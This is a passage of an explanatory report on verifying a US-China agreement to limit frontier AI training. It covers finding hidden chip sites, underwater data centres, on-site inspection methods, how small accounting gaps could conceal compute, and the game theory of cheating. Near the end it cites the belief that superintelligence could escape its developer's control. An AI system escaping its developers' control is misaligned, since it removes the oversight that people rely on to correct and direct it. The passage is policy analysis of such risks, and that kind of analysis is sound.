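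Sales records could reveal some sites that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts to the companies that own them, but it has located the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 secret sites with 1,000 chips each. Intelligence agencies may find much more than open research suggests, but nobody outside them can yet say how much.

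Even the 10,000-chip estimate is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put a data centre underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not be fully confident of ruling out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a hidden data center more likely to be on land, disguised or underground, than on the seabed. Seawater would cool a 100,000-chip underwater site, and a submarine cable could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts it might need, but maintenance would be the main problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have one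 about every half hour, and technicians could not easily reach a sealed capsule to reconnect a cable. Satellites might also spot the construction, which would need large shipyards and some of the world's 20 to 30 suitable cable-laying ships.

### What inspectors could check at a known site

Once inspectors know where a group of chips is, they have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened anyone who talked.

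The other three use technology:

- Security features inside a chip could keep a record of its work. Inspectors would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, so that inspectors could check whether it matched the declared work.
- Power meters could help inspectors estimate how much computing a site had done. They could then rerun samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted, and see whether all of it added up to the estimated total.

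Small gaps in inspectors' accounting matter a great deal at large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If inspectors could account for only 95% of that work, the other 5% could hide 5 × 10^23 operations, half of what MIRI's limit allows for a training run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5% would be five times the limit.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could evade the three technological methods until researchers make substantial progress. Some simpler measures are closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could jointly monitor data-centre entrances within two years, using fences and cameras similar to those already in place. This would show whether someone was moving chips in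 or out, but not what the chips were computing.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify limits on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even while assuming, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and at least one computing site that all parties had checked and trusted.

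If the number of chips needed for a given run falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. By then inspectors might have excellent equipment for monitoring declared chips but little chance of finding an undeclared site large enough for such a run. Governments that wanted such an agreement would do better to register existing chips early, while people still remember where they went, even if the monitoring equipment was not ready.

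### What would tempt each side to cheat

An agreement between the United States and China would remove several obstacles. Neither country would have to hold back while the other continued, and both could stop their companies from publishing dangerous models. They could exchange factory and electricity records and allow inspections, whereas a government acting alone must rely on satellites, spies and public information. They could also jointly pressure other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did, unless they enforced it globally.

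Whether either country would comply is another matter. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let G be what a government gains if it cheats without being caught, L what it loses if the other side catches it in time, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating pays if:

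(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If a government believes that winning the race would bring lasting dominance, and values that at 19 times the loss, the chance has to be at least 95%. Present methods probably cannot provide that against a carefully hidden site.

The United States would be tempted to cheat on a halt because it is ahead, and a secret project might need only a few months to secure a decisive lead. China would be tempted because a halt would preserve America's advantage, while secret work could close the gap. China may also have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that American officials cannot locate. Each country would expect the other to have hidden some chips, so it might doubt even an honest declaration.

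MIRI's plan leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke the agreement could move fast. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month once its owner expelled the inspectors. The other side would have that long to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack the site, though Scher and colleagues fear it might restart its own training instead. They note that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain might extend the time to respond to a decade or more, but they chose a less drastic plan so that people could keep using current AI.

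These temptations would be much weaker if both governments believed that superintelligence would escape its developer's control. Winning the race would then bring no benefit, so G would be zero or negative. MIRI's case for the agreement rests on that belief, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The limited dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 suggests this has not changed.

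Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest agreement to reduce the risk of surprise. Each country could still carry out large training runs but would declare them in advance and allow monitoring. Daley thinks both countries might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that was ahead and did expect its lead to become permanent would have good reason to refuse, because declaring its runs would give its rival time to respond.

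Inspections can also reveal more than the parties want to share. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors might have distinguished underground explosions from earthquakes, but they might also have spied. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects AI to make this problem worse, because the better analysis that would help inspectors detect more violations would also let them learn more secrets from the same records.

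An agreement to keep a few dangerous capabilities from terrorists might be easier to maintain than a general halt. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much when a company publishes a model with an expert virologist's skills, so even a moderate chance of being caught might deter them from allowing it. But as costs fell, the agreement would have to cover more and more other countries.
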